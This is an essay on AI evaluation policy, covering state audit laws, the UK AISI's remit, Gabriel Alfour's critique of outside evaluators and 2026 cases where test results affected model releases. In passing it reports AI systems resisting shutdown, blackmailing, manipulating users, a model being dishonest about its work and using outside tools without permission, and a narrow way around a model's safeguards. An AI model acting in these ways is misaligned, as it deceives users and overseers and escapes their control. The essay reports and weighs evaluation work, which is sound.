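The reach of a state law depends mostly on how it defines the risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk", including how they use outside evaluators. The harm has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

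- given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A model that unfairly turned down 100,000 loan applications would not meet this definition, however much money the applicants lost, because no single incident would have injured anyone or damaged property. Propensity and safeguard tests fit the definition much better. A developer could hardly judge whether a model might escape its control without studying how it behaves.

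Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, provides for independent audits of AI developers. If the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its plan for catastrophic risks, the law will create paid work for people who test capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, but none for people who measure bias.

Laws can also create demand for bias tests. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women, the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. But the law applies to the hiring tool and its user, so it doesn't give the auditor access to the general-purpose model the tool may depend on.

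The draft federal Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but according to Transformer, they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. So even an audit with a long list of risks might change little, as CAISI's experience suggests.

### The case for specialisation

A security institute can reasonably leave bias testing to others. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests related to national security, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. It also wanted AISI to concentrate on research that universities and companies couldn't or wouldn't do. A university can repeat the career-advice test with a public chatbot and invented teenagers, but would find it much harder to check whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work.

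Other bodies already deal with discrimination. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, for example, enforces equality law and knows far more about it than a team of cybersecurity experts and biologists. If AISI had to cover every risk, it could end up covering some of them badly.

A regulator may have the expertise to test a model but no access to it before release. In its job advertisement, AISI offers recruits pre-release access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power and colleagues who are social scientists. A regulator that has to wait for the public release can still run the career-advice test, but customers will already be using the model by the time the results come in. The regulator also can't see the training data or the developer's monitoring systems.

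The cost of a test also depends on whether the body running it already has access to the model. Suppose it costs £500,000 to negotiate access to an unreleased model and arrange security, and £50,000 to run a bias test. AISI has already paid for access, so the test would cost it £50,000, while a regulator without access would pay £550,000. Specialisation makes sense when expertise is the main expense, but when access costs far more than the test, it is wasteful to keep the only public body with access from running it.

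Governments could keep the division of labour but share access to models. An equality regulator could write the questions and scoring rules, and AISI could run the test during the time it already has with a model, then send back the results. A test made of short questions would take little of that time. Ministers would first have to withdraw or relax their instruction on bias. CAISI's work with OpenMined might eventually let a regulator run such a test itself without seeing a developer's secrets.

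## Does evaluation as a whole take effort from regulation and other safety work?

All kinds of evaluation could grow together and still leave people less safe if their growth held back something more useful. Some people who worry about human extinction from AI think this has happened. They want laws that stop companies from building dangerous systems, and they think testing has become a comfortable substitute for getting those laws passed.

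Gabriel Alfour makes this case in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, apparently from early 2026. He thinks that METR, Apollo Research and AISI do more harm than good, and that funders should stop giving evaluators more money. Alfour advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, and openly recommends funding it instead, so he has an interest in the outcome, as evaluators do.

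Alfour starts from a document in which Apollo Research explained how its work would reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require outside audits and require someone to act on worrying results. Alfour replies that no such regulations exist, so a developer can read a frightening report and release the model anyway. He thinks evaluators' work "is not worth much" until governments ban dangerous capabilities.

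Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, adds that most politicians have never heard of extinction risk from AI. If so, the scarce resource is people willing to tell them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, similarly argues in *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?* that no scientific result will replace campaigning, because too few people know enough about advanced AI to understand what a finding means. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also keep experts informed.

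Alfour's own group cites Palisade Research's report on models resisting shutdown and Anthropic's results on blackmail, both of which come from tests of what models tend to do. So he objects much more to the organisations that test models for developers before release than to testing itself.

### Who has to prove what?

Alfour also accuses evaluators of reversing the burden of proof by letting a company carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. He would make the company prove that its research won't kill everyone, since leading experts have warned that it might and agree on little else.

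When tests are inconclusive, the first rule lets the company release its model and the second doesn't. AISI says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system "safe". If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, inconclusive results will probably be common. The second rule could therefore amount to a ban for years, which Alfour would welcome.

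One commenter on the post replied that evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on the public. Companies can generally sell a product until a law prohibits it, so anyone who wants a law has to persuade legislators. In 1962 the US government began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, but only after a disaster caused public outcry, and earlier regulation had made the change easier.

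Safety cases also show that evaluations can work under Alfour's preferred rule. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that its system is safe, and test results are part of the evidence. Alfour's complaint is stronger against anyone who presents a clean test result as proof of safety.

### Would the effort have gone into laws?

Alfour says that evaluators "diverted attention and resources" from regulation, but he gives no figures. To show this, he would need to know what evaluators and their donors would have done otherwise. An engineer who builds tests of AI models' hacking ability might have become a campaigner, but could just as easily have taken a job at OpenAI. Donors can more easily shift their money from evaluations to work on regulation.

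Several commenters thought evaluators make regulation easier. Legislators like to have a working enforcement method before they pass a law, and if evaluators already test models voluntarily, the law only has to make developers cooperate. The alternative is to set up a powerful agency and let it work out the technical details later. One commenter thought this would need more political support and could produce an agency that does very little.

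Whether evaluators help depends partly on whether the law people want relies on test results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that campaigners have a 10 percent chance of passing a law if nobody builds up a field of evaluation. Building the field takes staff and donors from the campaign, which cuts the chance to 7 percent. But it also doubles the chance that a law based on test results will work, because somebody will know how to run the tests.

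| Law | Field of evaluation | Chance of passing | Chance of working if passed | Chance of a working law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits based on test results | No | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Limits based on test results | Yes | 7% | 60% | 4.2% |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | 7% | 30% | 2.1% |

For limits based on test results, evaluators are worth having unless they cut the chance of passing the law below 5 percent. They only do harm if the law is a ban, because a ban in this example doesn't need their tests. Evaluators might be of some use to a real ban, since someone would have to decide which systems it covers. The commenters would also dispute the fall from 10 to 7 percent, because they expect evaluators to make a law easier to pass.

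Another commenter worried that even accurate results could slow regulation. If an evaluator tells an official that a model can't cause a catastrophe yet, the official may relax, and later wish that someone had pushed harder. The commenter would rather share information selectively to increase concern. This would be a bad policy for an evaluator, because officials who found out would have little reason to believe its next warning.

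### Why funders might prefer tests

Another argument is that funders like evaluations because they reliably produce a visible result. A grant for a benchmark usually produces one, whereas theoretical research may produce no results and policy work may change no policy. AI companies then use the benchmark, so the funder can point to its influence and stay on good terms with the companies.

This is speculation about motives, and it doesn't fit every funder. The foundations behind Humanity AI gave most of their first named grants to other kinds of work, and Open Philanthropy funded capability tests because it thought existing ones weren't good enough.

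A company that wants to sell a coding model will pay to measure how well it codes anyway, so a charitable grant for that test may only save the company money. A new benchmark can also give companies another score to compete on. For example, a developer that trained its model to win a game that rewards lying could make it better at lying. Funders can avoid some of these problems by paying for tests that companies have little reason to run and by keeping the questions private.

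### Independence and self-interest

Alfour's last main criticism is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Developers decide who gets access, when they get it and what they may disclose. He quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as "actually providing meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements gave METR no formal authority to raise the alarm. People in the field have told him they would lose access if they publicly criticised a company.

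He also notes that many senior evaluators used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The reply is that few people understand these systems, so they will inevitably move between developers and evaluators, as financial experts move between Wall Street and its regulators. Critics of this reply say that evaluators who share friends and career prospects with developers may also share their blind spots, even if nobody acts dishonestly.

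Evaluators' actions are better evidence of their independence than their CVs. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack and AISI's figures on GPT-6 Astra were both unflattering to OpenAI. Both evaluators needed OpenAI's cooperation, so neither case shows full independence, but both suggest that evaluators can publish findings a developer dislikes. Alfour says that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to side with companies against regulation, but he doesn't name a law that any evaluator opposed.

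Leicht worries about dependence on donors, because the same funders often pay for evaluators and for supposedly independent policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then say that the policy groups are campaigning to get their sister organisations more work. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it had already driven away a lot of political support.

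His solution is for evaluators to become ordinary businesses with less of a mission, while governments and civil society groups decide what to test. Alfour, by contrast, wants evaluators to campaign openly and complains that they hardly mention extinction on their websites. If METR campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, its opponents would have an easy reason to dismiss its test results. If it became an ordinary business, it would depend more on its customers, which would worsen the problem Alfour describes unless someone other than developers bought its evaluations.

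### Results that nobody acts on

Leicht also worries that publishing alarming results without consequences leads people to ignore them. Writing when OpenAI's o1 was the usual example, he said no country required a model to achieve particular test results before release. Evaluators published their findings but rarely said whether the developer should release the model, and the release went ahead.

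Leicht argued that if evaluators' results on o1 showed serious immediate danger, evaluators should be publicly demanding that OpenAI stop. If the results only showed where the technology was heading, the release might be acceptable, but the dramatic coverage was misleading. He thought the second was closer to the truth, and he expected opponents of regulation to point out later that evaluators had worried about o1 and nothing bad had happened.

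Trust in alarming results could fall quickly if no harm follows them. Suppose a legislator gives equal probability to two views: that an alarming result means a 20 percent chance of serious harm from that model, and that it means a 1 percent chance. Ten models then come out with alarming results and none causes serious harm. The chance of this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, on the first view and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, on the second. The legislator should now lower the probability of the first view from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

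This would be a mistake if the ten results were warnings about later models, because evaluators would then have expected no harm from the models they tested. Leicht therefore wants evaluators to state whether each result concerns the current model or future ones. He also wants a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits, though a neutral body could make it instead of the evaluator. Alfour could agree with most of this, since a company ignoring a recommendation would at least give lawmakers a visible reason to pass a law.

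### Has a test ever stopped a release?

Alfour wrote that, as far as he knew, outside evaluations had never forced a company to do anything, and that no model had ever been "blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment". By October 2026, a developer's own tests had stopped a public release in at least one clear case.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without permission, using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the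 bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The propensity results stopped the release even though the capability results favoured it. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up too easily, so a developer that measured only completed tasks could have mistaken the problem for progress.

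*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay, while Mint reports that OpenAI dropped the model to work on the safety of future ones. Either way, a test result had a consequence, which is what Leicht wanted. However, OpenAI's public statements gave no figure for the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had fallen short or whether the next model would pass.

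OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It had spent months explaining incidents involving its agents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after its announcement. Its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products, was also the next day, so the decision probably had a real commercial cost.

This doesn't refute Alfour, because the tests were OpenAI's own. The earlier GPT-6 Astra is a closer test of his claim, because OpenAI released it despite AISI's findings about unsanctioned attacks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in those tests, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that customers would get a safer product than the one AISI tested. Still, OpenAI decided for itself how much the results mattered.

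An outside finding took two released models off the market in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

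This was hardly a success for formal evaluation, because nobody has publicly shown that the finding came from one, and the formal tests had gone well. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a method that broadly defeated them. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the government described only one narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other models could do the same thing, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases.

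The episode partly supports Alfour's view and partly counts against it. Anthropic used its good test results to argue against a restriction, as he would expect a developer to do. But the results didn't stop the government from acting, and it acted under export-control powers that didn't depend on a new AI law.

Outside testers have had smaller effects on how models behave. For example, Google made Gemini less likely to try to manipulate users after FAR.AI's tests. Such findings can make a model safer without delaying its release, so they wouldn't appear in a count of blocked releases.

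Testing before release can also come too late. Mint notes that many of the known security incidents involved OpenAI models that the company never intended to release. Alfour similarly says that much of the danger may come during development. A law that only required tests before release would not have covered those models, though evaluators with access during training might have tested them.

### The audit laws and the White House accord

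Alfour's claim that no regulation requires outside audits was too broad, and the laws of 2026 have made it even less accurate. Commenters on his post listed laws in the EU, South Korea and several American states, and one pointed out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluations of systemic risks. Illinois has since provided for independent audits. Apollo's first assumption is therefore coming true in some places.

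Its second assumption, that developers would have to act on worrying results, has held up less well. Developers make many of the judgments themselves under the EU's rules, and the proposed federal audit law would let them ignore the auditor. Alfour could fairly say that legislators have adopted testing but left out most of the consequences for worrying results.

It is harder to tell whether evaluators helped to pass these laws. One commenter said that, as far as they knew, evaluators' work was often "quite instrumental", but gave no example. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they use outside evaluators, which is easier to require when such evaluators already exist. But Fathom, which is not an evaluator, promoted the idea of licensing auditors. The paid work may also go to large consultancies, as Anthropic's choice of Accenture suggests. Legislators could therefore rely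 on methods that METR and Apollo developed without relying on the organizations themselves.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The critics have reason to be suspicious of this. The day before, CBS News reported that Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, wanted companies to manage any safety risks themselves. If opponents of binding rules accept auditors, they may well offer auditors as an alternative to rules.

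But the accord displaced a law only if one would otherwise have passed, and a president who rejected guardrails was unlikely to sign one that autumn. Many people who want more evaluation also want regulation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, asked policymakers for both auditors inside AI companies and "concrete safety requirements". The critics will have much better evidence if companies or legislators cite the accord as a reason to reject the federal audit law.
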